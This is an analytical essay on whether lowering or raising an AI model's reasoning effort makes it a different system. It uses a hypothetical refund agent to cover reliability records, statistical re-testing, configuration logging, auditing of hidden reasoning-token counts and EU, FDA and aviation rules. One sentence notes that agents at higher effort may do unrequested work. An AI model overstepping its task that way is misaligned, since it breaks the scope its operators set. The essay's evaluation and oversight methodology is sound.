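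The date is the part operators are most likely to leave out. If the refund company had run its agent through Claude Code on a Max plan and saved a complete copy of its settings on 3 March and again on 5 March, the two files would be identical, even though the agent made its decisions at high effort on the first date and medium effort on the second. The company could find out that its record covers both levels only by checking the dates against Anthropic's changelog.

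## Whether the same model at lower effort is a different system

If the refund company finds that its record mixes high-effort and medium-effort decisions, it has to decide whether to treat them as one record. Whether the agent at medium effort is still the same system depends on why someone is asking. The manager wants to know whether the old results still help predict next week's errors. A customer who was wrongly denied a refund wants to know who is responsible for the change. The company's lawyer wants to know whether the law treats the agent as a new or modified product that needs a new assessment.

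Whether the agent counts as a different system can depend on whether the question is about reliability, responsibility or regulation. If an employee lowers the agent from high to low effort, the 500 checked decisions no longer give a dependable error rate, because nobody has checked the agent at low effort. The company is responsible for the change, because its own employee made it. The EU's AI Act probably requires no new assessment, because its strictest rules cover uses such as hiring and credit assessment, not refunds for mail-order goods.

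If the maker of the harness lowers the default effort level, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March, the evidence is just as doubtful, but the company using the harness didn't make the decision. That company still bears some responsibility, because it could have prevented the change by specifying the effort level in its requests.

An employer might also buy a tool that ranks job applicants and lower it to medium effort, a level the vendor tested and documented before the sale. The vendor's results at medium give the employer some evidence about the new setting. The AI Act covers the tool, but it probably doesn't count the employer's change as a modification, because the vendor had planned for it.

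The answers to these questions are easy to confuse. A lawyer may correctly tell a manager that a change needs no new assessment, but that doesn't tell the manager how many refunds the agent will get wrong.

### The argument from the record

The case for treating the low-effort agent as different, for the manager's purposes, has four premises:

1. A reliability record describes the outcomes of the configuration that produced it.
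2. The effort level is part of the configuration, and changing it can change the outcomes by an amount that nobody knows in advance.
3. To use the record for another configuration, an operator needs a reason to expect about the same outcomes.
4. An operator who hasn't tested the new effort level usually has no such reason.

It follows that the operator shouldn't carry the record over without a test.

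The second premise is only that changing the effort level can change outcomes a lot, which is enough for the argument. It doesn't always do so, since some agents do equally well at every level on easy tasks. Published comparisons establish that large changes are possible. On Argo-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 17 points lower at low effort than at medium.

The third premise allows for small differences between the recorded situations and new ones, which the first premise can seem to rule out. Operators always use records despite such differences. Next week's customers won't be the ones in the sample, and if that made the 500 decisions useless, nobody could learn from experience. The company has good reason to think that next week's requests will resemble last month's, and it can check by comparing them. It has no comparable reason to think that the agent will decide equally well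 with less reasoning.

Old results can also count for something without counting in full. Suppose the clerk checks 100 low-effort decisions and finds 80 right. Counted alone, they give an accuracy of 80%. Pooled with the 450 right out of 500 from high effort, they give 530 out of 600, or 88%. Statisticians sometimes compromise by giving each old result a reduced weight, a method known as a power prior. If ten old decisions count as much as one new one, the estimate is

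(0.1 × 450 + 80) / (0.1 × 500 + 100) = 125 / 150 ≈ 83%.

The weight of 0.1 is a judgement about how similar the two configurations are, which can't be worked out from the old record. If the company adds the two sets together, it assumes that effort makes no difference, and the large old sample will hide most of the drop.

Part of the record remains useful after the change. The company still knows what kinds of requests come in and what the clerk decided was right in each of the 500 cases. The only doubt is whether the agent's past performance predicts how it will do at the new setting.

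### Unchanged weights

Someone at the company may object that it seems odd to call the model at lower effort a different system, since its weights are the same at every effort level.

However, refund decisions don't depend on the weights alone, because the model has learned to respond differently to each effort level. In DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, one set of weights reproduces the behavior of several specialist models that the developers trained separately.

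The same distinction applies to people. If the company told its clerk to spend two minutes on each request instead of ten, she would be the same employee, with the same contract and knowledge of the rules, but her old error rate would not reliably predict her new one.

Because the weights are the same at every effort level, a fact the model never learned in training will be missing at all of them, unless a tool supplies it. If the agent has failed on every request in Finnish because the model knows little Finnish, the company should expect those failures to continue at low effort. In that case, the old failures are better evidence of how the agent will perform at low effort than the old successes, because less reasoning is unlikely to make up for missing knowledge but could easily make the agent fail some requests it used to get right.

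### Small differences and the harm at stake

Almost any change can slightly alter an agent's results, even when the company only corrects a comma in the prompt or the provider moves the model to new hardware. If every such change produced a different system, no past record would stay valid for long.

Moon takes a similar view, counting Claude Sonnet 5 with high effort stated and with effort omitted as two distinct contracts. This is sensible for keeping records, because a distinction that wasn't logged can't be recovered later, but it is too fine a standard for deciding when to repeat a test.

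A better standard is the harm that a change could cause. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 requests a month, a wrong decision costs 20 euros on average, and low effort would save the company 600 euros a month. The largest drop in accuracy that still leaves the company no worse off is

monthly saving / (requests × cost of an error) = 600 / (2,000 × 20) = 1.5 percentage points.

If the drop is smaller, the company can treat the two levels as the same system for this decision. If the typical mistake instead cancelled an order worth 300 euros, the largest acceptable drop would be only 0.1 points. The same change of effort, with the same effect on accuracy, could therefore leave the agent practically the same for one company but not for another.

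The calculation leaves out harm to anyone but the company. If a customer is wrongly denied a 40-euro refund, the mistake may even look like a saving on the company's books, so a fair threshold has to include the customer's loss.

With 500 checked decisions, the uncertainty is about three points in either direction, which is too large to rule out a drop of 0.1 points. Removing the agent's permission to cancel orders would be the more practical safeguard.

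An operator can use the threshold to judge whether a measured difference matters, but not to decide which changes to test, since the size of a difference isn't known until it is measured. For that decision, the operator has to rely on how similar changes have turned out elsewhere. Lowering effort has lowered agents' scores by 17 points, and there is no record of correcting a comma doing the same. Small prompt edits can still do harm, however. Anthropic's instruction to write less lowered Claude's results by 3% on one test.

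Several small changes can also add up. Three one-point drops would each pass the 1.5-point threshold, but together they would total three points, twice what the company can accept. To prevent this, the company has to compare each new configuration with the one the clerk originally checked.

### Variation that was already there

With adaptive thinking, an agent at high effort already reasons at length on some requests and hardly at all on others. Its record therefore includes many decisions made with little reasoning, so one could also object that a low-effort agent is doing nothing new.

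The record reflects a particular mixture, however, and lower effort changes the mixture. Suppose the agent is right 94% of the time when it reasons at length and 84% when it reasons briefly. If it reasons at length on 60% of requests at high effort and on 20% at low effort, its accuracy falls from

0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 84 = 90%

to

0.2 × 94 + 0.8 × 84 = 86%.

Each low-effort decision resembles some decision in the record, but the average is four points lower.

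An operator who has logged reasoning tokens could estimate low-effort accuracy by giving more weight to the briefly reasoned decisions in the old record, but the estimate would probably be too high. At high effort, the model reasons briefly mainly on requests that look easy. At low effort, it also reasons briefly on some harder ones, and its accuracy on those is likely to be below 84%.

The objection does show that an agent can change even when its effort level doesn't. If customers start sending different kinds of requests, the amount of reasoning can change while the setting is still "high". This gives operators another reason to check regularly whether their records still hold, but it doesn't justify relying on those records after a change of effort.

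### The new level may do as well

Low effort may be good enough for refunds, and many operators probably pay for reasoning that makes no difference to their results. The argument from the record is compatible with this, because it concerns what the operator can know before testing.

The company's old record shows that the agent made 450 correct decisions at high effort, but not how many of them needed high effort. The record would look the same whether that number was zero or 100. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, something whose value the buyer can't judge even after using it. For example, a car owner whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the mechanic had to replace the part.

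Benchmarks and the provider's guidance can give some evidence of whether lower effort will change an agent's reliability. If the task resembles one on which the model did equally well at every level, the operator has some reason to expect little change. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, that may be enough to justify lowering the effort first and checking the results afterwards. An operator who considers the low-effort agent a different system can still use it, but should treat the first weeks as a trial and count its errors separately.

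### Five changes of effort

In the simplest case, an operator lowers effort for the whole agent. The old accuracy is then an optimistic estimate, but not a guaranteed upper limit, because agents sometimes do better with less effort. The old list of requests that need no review is even less dependable, because changing the effort also changes which requests the agent gets right.

An operator might lower effort only for helper agents. Suppose a helper searches for a customer's earlier claims, and the main agent decides correctly 91% of the time when the search is complete but only 40% of the time when the helper misses a claim. If lower effort reduces the share of complete searches from 98% to 90%, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The operator's past record covers both agents working together, so it no longer applies as it stands, even though the main agent hasn't changed.

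Even an improvement in one component can have this effect. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes an imaginary hospital with several linked AI systems. One rates the risk of an operation, and its vendor updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. Other systems use those ratings to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. After the update, they receive ratings unlike those in their own tests, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

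Raising effort is less likely to lower average accuracy. If the refund company moves from high to xhigh, 90% is a reasonable cautious estimate until it has new results. There are exceptions. Sun and colleagues found in 2026 that Kimi K3 solved 72 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 at high effort and 65 at max, though with one run per task the difference could be chance.

Raising effort usually preserves the record as an estimate of average accuracy, but not the list of requests that can go unreviewed or the estimate of the worst likely loss. Those are no safer to rely on than after a reduction in effort, because the set of solved tasks changes, the agent may do unrequested work, and longer runs can reach time and step limits. An operator whose agent can take only low-stakes, reversible actions can raise effort with little worry.

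When the company moves to a new model version and keeps the setting at "medium", the old record is at least as doubtful as it would be after a change of effort on the same model. The weights are new, and "medium" may mean a different amount of reasoning. People tend to assume continuity because the settings file looks the same. Sun and colleagues want providers to specify what each effort level controls, in tokens, length of runs and behaviour, which would let operators match levels between versions by more than their names.

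A model's name can also cover more than one version. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it keeps revising its models. The report's comparison figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots, so they may differ slightly from those OpenAI published before.

With escalation after failure, the company's high-effort record may not hold for the retries, because they are an unusual selection of requests that the agent has already got wrong once. If a check sends back 150 failed decisions, the recorded accuracy of 90% suggests that high effort will correct 135 of them, but the actual number may be far lower.

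To estimate the reliability of the whole procedure, the company would need to know how both levels perform on the same requests, not just each level's separate success rate, and how often its check is wrong.

### How evaluators list effort levels

Organisations that test many models have had to decide whether to list each effort level separately. *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, a comparison page from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts each effort level as a separate "model". It lists five for Claude Opus 5 and six for GPT-5.6 Sol, which can also run without reasoning. Each level has its own average cost per task and its own score on version 4.3.2 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both released in July 2026.

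| Effort level | Claude Opus 5: score | Claude Opus 5: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: score | GPT-5.6 Sol: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 51 | $5.86 | 47 | $1.99 |
| xhigh | 50 | $4.88 | 44 | $1.18 |
| High | 48 | $3.61 | 42 | $0.81 |
| Medium | 45 | $2.19 | 39 | $0.50 |
| Low | 39 | $1.10 | 33 | $0.26 |
| Reasoning off | not listed | not listed | 28 | not given |

At the same effort level, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score four to six points apart on this index. Reducing Claude Opus 5 from high to low effort lowers its score by nine points, which puts it below GPT-5.6 Sol at high. Most operators would retest their agent after switching from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, but that switch, at the same effort level, changes the score less than going from high to low effort does.

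Claude Opus 5 at low effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort both score 39, but they could fail on different tasks, so equal scores don't make two configurations interchangeable.

The company isn't consistent about the word "model". Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* presents the release on a single page and lists the six settings as rows. It gives one release date and one price per token, which is reasonable because these are the same for all six, but performance varies by setting. For instance, the average wait before the answer begins ranges from 1.89 seconds with reasoning off to 45.97 seconds at max.

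Listing each effort level separately also changes how Artificial Analysis ranks models. In *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026), the company found that for every effort level of Terra, some level of Luna or Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less. A comparison of the three models at one effort level each could have missed this.

Artificial Analysis uses AI models to grade some of its tests, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also states the effort level of each judge. One panel, which compares pairs of submissions, consists of Claude Opus 5 at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol at medium and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high. Ratings on that test are set relative to GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating the company fixed at 1,000. If someone changed that model's effort level without noting it, every other rating would lose its reference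 point. A company that uses a second AI model to check refunds should record the checker's effort level for the same reason.

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, writes a configuration for each model it tests, listing the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. It often repeats a test at several levels. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects the results with a line and describes them as the same model at different reasoning levels. ARC Prize therefore calls these one model, while Artificial Analysis counts them as several, but neither applies a score from one level to another.

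Some effort levels may be missing from ARC Prize's results. It says that timeouts and similar faults, which it sees more often at higher levels, can stop it from finishing a test, and it promises to report which levels it left out and why. It also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which is more likely to exclude high effort than low. Each published score comes from a single run, so a small difference between two levels may be due to chance.

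For GPT-5.6, OpenAI likewise reports a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. Because results are reported this way, an operator who looks up a model's published score can usually find out which effort level produced it, and should check that it matches the one in use. Reporting the levels separately doesn't prove that they are different systems, since evaluators need separate entries to chart score against cost either way.

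### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties, which fall on "high-risk" systems, don't apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into products, Data Protection Report (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028.

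Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor (the Act's "provider") must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets requirements such as those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A "substantial modification" makes the system legally new, so it needs another assessment. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or modify the purpose for which the vendor assessed it, according to CERRE.

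Lowering effort doesn't change the purpose of a tool that ranks job applicants, so whether it counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the vendor planned for the change and whether the tool still complies with the requirements. If the vendor assessed the tool at low, medium and high effort, an employer can move between those levels without making it a new system. If the vendor assessed only high effort, switching to low effort looks like a substantial modification if it makes the tool too inaccurate to meet the requirements, but not if the tool performs just as well.

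An employer who hasn't tested the tool can't know which of these is true, and the Act's wording doesn't quite settle what follows. The definition covers a change that affects compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces an explanatory passage from the front of the Act, refers to a change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. An untested reduction in effort could be enough under this broader wording, but courts can use recitals only to interpret the articles, not to override them.

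The Act also has an exception for changes that the vendor determined in advance, which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces. It covers systems that continue to learn after sale, if the vendor described the changes in the technical documentation. Changing the effort level involves no learning, so the exception doesn't fit it well. A vendor who wants to offer several effort levels can instead include them in the first assessment and rely on the general definition.

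CERRE discusses a case similar to a change of effort, in which an HR department uses the vendor's settings to adjust how a tool scores applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The tool may become riskier even though nobody has changed its code or training data. CERRE doesn't decide whether this is a substantial modification and asks the EU's AI Office to clarify such cases in its guidelines, which the office was still preparing in June 2026.

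CERRE also suggests criteria for those guidelines, including a change in behaviour or output that significantly affects how well the system does its job. That would cover a harmful reduction in effort. Its list of technical changes doesn't include effort itself, but it does mention revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, which sounds more like an increase in effort than a reduction.

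The result also affects who is responsible, because an employer who substantially modifies a purchased system becomes its provider under the Act and takes over the vendor's duties, including the new assessment. CERRE points out that this lets vendors choose who bears the burden. They can pay to assess every effort level, which protects customers who change the setting, or save money by assessing only the highest level and leave customers with the risk. The Act doesn't appear to require an employer who makes such a change to tell the vendor.

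Helper agents are unlikely to be exempt from the rules just because they are separate. To determine whether a system is high-risk, the EU's draft guidelines treat linked agents as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. CERRE considers it unclear where a modification lies when several systems interact, though it would be natural to look at the whole system again when judging a change to one helper.

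CERRE proposes a periodic review of whether accumulated small changes have together become substantial. It also recommends that the rules should normally not cover routine updates. Companies that sell or use AI, including Microsoft and Booking.com, supported or contributed to the series in which the analysis appeared, and they would benefit from that recommendation. The concern behind the recommendation is still reasonable, because a company that faces a full assessment after every improvement may stop improving its system.

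### US rules for medical devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit procedure for planned changes. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how each will be tested and introduced, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

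Effort settings would fit well in such a plan. The maker of a device that drafts radiology reports could name the model version, list the effort levels it may use, and fix in advance the test that each level must pass. If the plan didn't mention effort, the usual rule for most moderate-risk devices would apply, which requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The word "could" makes this rule stricter than the definition in the AI Act, because a manufacturer can't avoid it merely by not measuring the effect. But the manufacturer first judges what is significant, and may decide that a small reduction in effort is not.

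US aviation law comes closest to the argument from the record. Section 21.93 of the Federal Aviation Regulations defines a minor change to an aircraft's design as one with no appreciable effect on its weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects its airworthiness. Every other change is major, and anyone applying to make one has to supply evidence that the altered design still meets the safety requirements.

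The rule covers the certified design of aircraft, engines and propellers, so it doesn't apply to a refund agent. But if a certified aircraft's design included an AI model at a fixed effort level, lowering that level would be a major change whenever it appreciably affected the aircraft's reliability. This would be true even though the weights stayed the same, because the rule classifies a change by its effect, not by how much of the product it alters. The word "appreciable" is as open to judgement as "significant" is in the rule for medical devices.

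The aviation rule treats gains and losses in reliability the same way. Raising effort enough to make the aircraft appreciably more reliable would also be a major change, and the applicant would have to show that the new design was safe before anyone flew with it.

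## What to log and how to re-test after a change of effort

The refund company probably has no legal duty to test its agent at low effort, so it has to decide for itself how much evidence it needs. It can compare two effort levels only if it knows which one produced each decision. A saved settings file doesn't always show this, so the company has to log the configuration with every request it sends to the model.

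### A log entry that identifies the configuration

The table shows an imaginary entry for one request to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each run has several entries with the same run number, because the effort level can change between steps.

| Field | Sample value | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 20417, step 3 | Shows whether effort changed partway through the run |
| Date and time | 4 December 2026, 09:12 UTC | Lets the company match the run to the provider's changelog |
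| Model requested | gpt-5.6-sol | Shows whether the company asked for an exact version or an alias |
| Model served | gpt-5.6-sol | Shows which version answered |
| Effort requested | low | Distinguishes a chosen level from "not set" |
| Effort applied | low, reported by OpenAI | Reveals a changed default or an add-on that overrides the setting |
| Thinking mode | standard | Distinguishes standard from pro; for Claude, adaptive, fixed budget or off |
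| Output cap | 25,000 tokens | Helps explain truncated answers |
| Output tokens | 1,140 | Gives the total that the provider bills |
| Reasoning tokens | 820 | Shows how much the model reasoned on this request |
| Stop reason | finished normally | Separates truncated answers from wrong ones |
| Duration | 14 seconds | Gives a measurement that doesn't come from the provider |
| Harness version | 3.4.1 | Reveals changes in tools, history or step limits |
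| Prompt and permissions | version 12 | Reveals edits that could change behaviour at the same effort level |
| Outcome, added after the run | refund paid, clerk agrees | Turns the log into a reliability record |

The model served can differ from the model requested. When Moon requested "gpt-5.4-mini", the response contained the dated name gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17. If OpenAI later pointed the short name at another version, a log of only the requested names wouldn't show the change.

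Reasoning token counts can reveal problems that accuracy scores don't. In Moon's preliminary tests, Claude Sonnet at low effort solved two problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition with about 10 output tokens each. That is too few for any real reasoning, so the model had probably seen the answers in training. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. Anthropic reports the reasoning token count with each response, but when a response is streamed, only the last piece with usage figures includes the count, so logging software that stops reading early will miss it.

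The outcome field needs more categories than "right" and "wrong". Moon sorted every call into one of five: right, wrong, no answer because the model reached the output cap, no answer for another reason, and failure of the provider's service. A call that reached the cap but still contained a valid final answer counted as right or wrong. Moon also saved each raw response before a program extracted the answer, so a bug in that program couldn't be mistaken for a service failure. The refund company would need a sixth category for requests the agent passes to the clerk.

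### What a response can confirm about effort

OpenAI's responses include the effort level applied, so an operator can compare it with the level requested. Claude's responses gave Moon only indirect evidence of the level. When a response without reasoning left the setting unclear, Moon marked the setting as documented but not confirmed. An operator can similarly log "high, according to the documentation" instead of "high".

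Even a confirmed label doesn't show whether the provider has changed what "high" does. To detect this, the company could run the same 30 old requests every week and compare the number of reasoning tokens. If the median halved while the rest of the configuration stayed the same, the company would have good reason to check its recent decisions. It couldn't draw the same conclusion from live traffic alone, because customers might have sent easier requests that week.

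### Auditing hidden reasoning

The provider counts the hidden reasoning tokens itself, so users can't check the number. An inflated count would raise the bill and could also hide a real cut in reasoning, because the logs would still show the usual number.

Two 2025 papers propose ways to audit these counts. In *CoIn*, the provider gives an outside auditor coded fingerprints of the reasoning, and the auditor uses them to check the number of tokens and whether they are relevant to the answer. This method detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* instead estimates the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer, and reports low relative error on mathematical, coding, medical and general questions.

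However, in *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods and a third, and concluded that an audit can't guarantee honest counts if its evidence comes from the provider. They simulated dishonest providers, so the result isn't evidence that any real provider inflates its counts.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding scheme, in which every company that handles a request signs a record of it, including any broker that passes requests on to a provider. An auditor then matches each request the provider accepted to exactly one receipt, which exposes a bill that charges for one call twice and omits another. To show that the token count belongs to a real computation, the provider can run the model on protected hardware that certifies which program ran, or it can commit to the evidence straight away and produce a cryptographic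 proof when someone audits the bill.

With signed receipts alone, Du and colleagues' system handled 94.4 to 107.4% as much traffic as an ordinary one, depending on the model. The proofs take longer to produce, but the provider can postpone them. In a replay of eight calls, postponing them cut the time spent on the protocol during the calls from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The bigger obstacle is that an operator can't add this system to Claude, GPT or Gemini without the provider's cooperation.

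Sun and colleagues also call for verifiable reasoning charges, though even an accurate bill wouldn't show whether the reasoning was necessary.

### Telemetry standards

Most companies don't design their logs from scratch. OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording software activity, defines common field names so that different monitoring tools can read the same data. The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes the model requested, the model that answered, the output cap, the stop reason, the reasoning tokens and the agent's version, but it has no field for effort. OpenTelemetry has since moved these definitions to a separate collection, so an operator should check which edition its software follows. The names may also change, as OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still listed their status as "Development" in April 2026.

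Some companies have added their own fields. Traceloop, which makes monitoring software, defines one for the reasoning effort named in a request to OpenAI. That field doesn't record the level applied, and it would stay empty for an operator who relies on the default. Traceloop and OpenTelemetry also use different names for the reasoning-token count, so a dashboard built for one may not show the count logged under the other's name.

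Claude Code can export its activity in OpenTelemetry's format, and freeCodeCamp reports that the data can show usage by model and effort level. Anthropic says operators can attach custom labels to every exported measurement and event. The refund company could number its configurations and label each record with the number, such as "config=7". If a label contains a space, Claude Code drops all the custom labels from those records without reporting an error. The label shows only the configuration the operator intended, so it can't replace a record of the effort level actually applied.

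The configuration log doesn't need full messages, which would contain customers' names and complaints. OpenTelemetry warns that message fields are likely to hold personal data. The company can store the requests it wants to reuse as tests separately and let fewer people read them.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations that could create a risk or lead to a substantial modification. The Act doesn't mention effort settings, but a change of effort could be a substantial modification in some cases. A vendor whose logs leave out the effort level would struggle to identify such a change.

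Under Article 19, the vendor must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for a company that uses the system, such as an employer with a tool that ranks job applicants. These duties don't apply yet and are unlikely to cover the refund agent, but six months is a useful minimum for its configuration log. Keeping the log longer is better because the company may want to compare next year's agent with the one the clerk originally checked.

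### Running the same requests at both levels

The best evidence about low effort comes from running the same requests at both levels. Comparing last month's high-effort decisions with this month's low-effort ones would make low effort look worse than it is if customers had sent harder requests this month.

The company already has 500 old requests and knows the right decision for each. Before reusing them, it has to remove the clerk's decisions from the order notes, restore the order records to their earlier state, and replace the payment tool with one that moves no money. It should also run the two effort levels in random order, which Moon's comparison didn't do.

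The agent should run every request at least twice at high effort, and also at low effort. The two high-effort runs show how many outcomes change when the setting doesn't. Suppose 40 decisions go from right to wrong between those runs and 42 go from wrong to right. If 45 decisions then go from right to wrong at low effort and 41 go from wrong to right, that is no sign that effort matters. If 80 go from right to wrong and only 30 from wrong to right, low effort has probably made the agent worse.

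The new high-effort runs also show whether the re-test is comparable to the original test. If the agent got 450 right last spring and gets only 410 right now at the same effort level, something else has changed. The company might have restored the order records incorrectly, or the provider might have updated the model. The company should find the cause before drawing any conclusion about low effort.

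### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

GPT-5.6-sol lost eight of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and gained five when Sun and colleagues raised its effort from high to xhigh. An exact paired test looks only at the 13 tasks whose outcome changed. If effort made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to five, in either direction, is

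p = 2 × 2,380 / 8,192 ≈ 0.58,

where 8,192 is the number of possible sequences of 13 tosses, and 2,380 of them contain eight or more heads.

A p-value of 0.58 gives no evidence that the success rate changed, but it doesn't show that the rate stayed the same. The net loss is 3.4 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 11.3 points worse to 4.5 points better. An operator who reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" could accept an agent that fails about one more task in every nine than before.

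Sun and colleagues give a clearer example in their comparison of the original and corrected versions of SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.6-terra's solve rate fell by 11.4 points after they removed the leaked answers. It failed seven tasks it had previously solved and solved two it had previously failed. A drop that large would matter to almost any operator, but with only 44 tasks the test couldn't distinguish it from chance (p = 0.18).

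### A margin fixed in advance

A non-inferiority test checks whether the new configuration is worse than the old one by no more than a fixed margin. The company estimates the change in accuracy and calculates the largest plausible loss. The new configuration passes only if that loss is smaller than the margin. With too few tasks, it usually fails because a large loss remains plausible, whereas an ordinary significance test is more likely to find "no difference" when the sample is too small.

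The table shows three possible results for 1,000 refund requests and a margin of 3 points. The largest plausible loss is the one-sided 95% limit.

| Lost at low effort | Gained at low effort | Change in accuracy | Largest plausible loss | p-value of ordinary test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 71 | −0.4 points | 2.4 points | 0.80 | Passes |
| 84 | 62 | −2.2 points | 4.2 points | 0.08 | Fails |
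| 20 | 5 | −1.5 points | 2.3 points | 0.004 | Passes |

The agent in the second row fails even though the ordinary test shows no significant difference. In the third row, low effort is almost certainly worse, but by less than the company has decided to accept.

The margin should be based on what mistakes cost. For the refund company it is 1.5 points, the increase in mistakes that would cost as much as the 600 euros saved each month. The company has to fix the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise someone who wants the saving could see that a loss of 2.4 points is plausible and then decide that 3 is acceptable.

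### How many requests the test needs

The approximate number of tasks for a paired non-inferiority test is

n = (z_a + z_b)² × d / m²

where d is the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two levels and m is the margin. The value z_a sets the risk of accepting a level that is worse by the full margin. For a risk of 5% it is 1.645. The value z_b sets the chance of passing when the two levels are equally good, known as the power. For 80% it is 0.842.

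The formula follows from scoring each task −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 for no change. If the levels are equally accurate, these scores have a variance of d, so their average over n tasks has a standard error of √(d/n). The margin has to be (z_a + z_b) times this standard error.

For GPT-5.6-sol, d was 13/89, or 0.146. With a margin of 3 points, the result is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.146 / 0.03² ≈ 1,000.

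Sun and colleagues' 89 tasks would have been enough only for a margin of about 10 points. If each effort level used different tasks, the test would need about 1,870 tasks per level, because chance differences in difficulty would add noise.

| Share of outcomes that differ | Margin 1.5 points | Margin 3 points | Margin 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,370 | 340 | 120 |
| 14.6% | 4,010 | 1,000 | 360 |
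| 18% | 4,950 | 1,240 | 450 |

The bottom row fits a refund agent that has a 10% chance of failing on any request. An agent that nearly always fails on the same kind of request needs a much smaller sample. The company can estimate d from its two sets of high-effort runs, although d may be larger between runs at different effort levels.

These numbers assume that low effort is exactly as good as high effort. If it's one point worse, the company needs about 2,260 requests instead of 1,000 to have the same chance of passing with a 3-point margin.

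Running each request several times can partly make up for a shortage of requests. If the agent has the same 10% chance of failing on every request at both levels, running each request three times per level cuts the variance from 0.18 to 0.06, and about 410 requests are then enough for a 3-point margin. The company needs a 1.5-point margin, so it would have to run its 500 old requests about ten times at each level. Each high-effort run costs more than 0.30 euros, since switching to low effort saves that much. The 5,000 high-effort runs would therefore cost more than 1,500 euros, or two and a half months of the expected saving.

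Repeating the same requests doesn't replace testing a varied set. When calculating uncertainty, Moon treated the 150 calls per setting as 30 independent cases because they covered only 30 problems. If the 500 old requests include no orders from Finland, running them ten times won't show how the agent handles Finnish orders.

### Errors by type and rare severe errors

Accuracy can stay the same while serious mistakes replace minor ones, so the company has to count errors by type. If it tests ten types separately at the 5% level and the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one type will appear to change by luck. Before the test, the company should therefore pick the one or two types for which an increase would be enough to stop the change of effort, such as cancelling an order the customer wants to keep. It can investigate shifts in the other types without treating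 them as reasons to stop.

Severe errors are often too rare to appear in a test. If the agent makes none in 150 runs, the highest rate r that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − r)^150 = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.02.

At 2,000 requests a month, a rate of 2% would mean 40 wrongly cancelled orders. At 300 euros each, they would cost 12,000 euros, twenty times the monthly saving. If the true rate is 1%, there is still a 22% chance that 150 runs will show no wrongly cancelled orders.

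For other sample sizes, if no run has a severe error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 runs on different requests, all without a severe error. Moon's statistical method gave an upper limit of zero when none of 150 calls on 30 problems came close to the output cap, and Moon warns that this limit is uninformative. Claude Fable 5 answered 30 problems once each without coming close to the cap, and an exact method gave an upper limit of 11.6%.

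Since few operators can test thousands of runs, it's usually better to prevent a severe error than to estimate its rate.

### Three policies for the old record

After lowering the effort level, the company can discard its 500 high-effort results, keep them at full value, or give them partial weight. Suppose the clerk has checked 200 low-effort decisions and found 174 right, and the company requires at least 88.5% accuracy before it lets the agent work unsupervised.

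| Weight of each old result | Estimated accuracy at low effort |
|---|---|
| 0 (discard) | 87.0% |
| 0.1 | 87.6% |
| 0.5 | 88.7% |
| 1 (keep) | 89.1% |

The agent passes at a weight of 0.5 but not at 0.1, so approval would depend on how much the company trusts results from another effort level. The company should check more decisions before deciding whether to approve the agent. If the agent passed even at a weight of zero, the choice of weight wouldn't matter.

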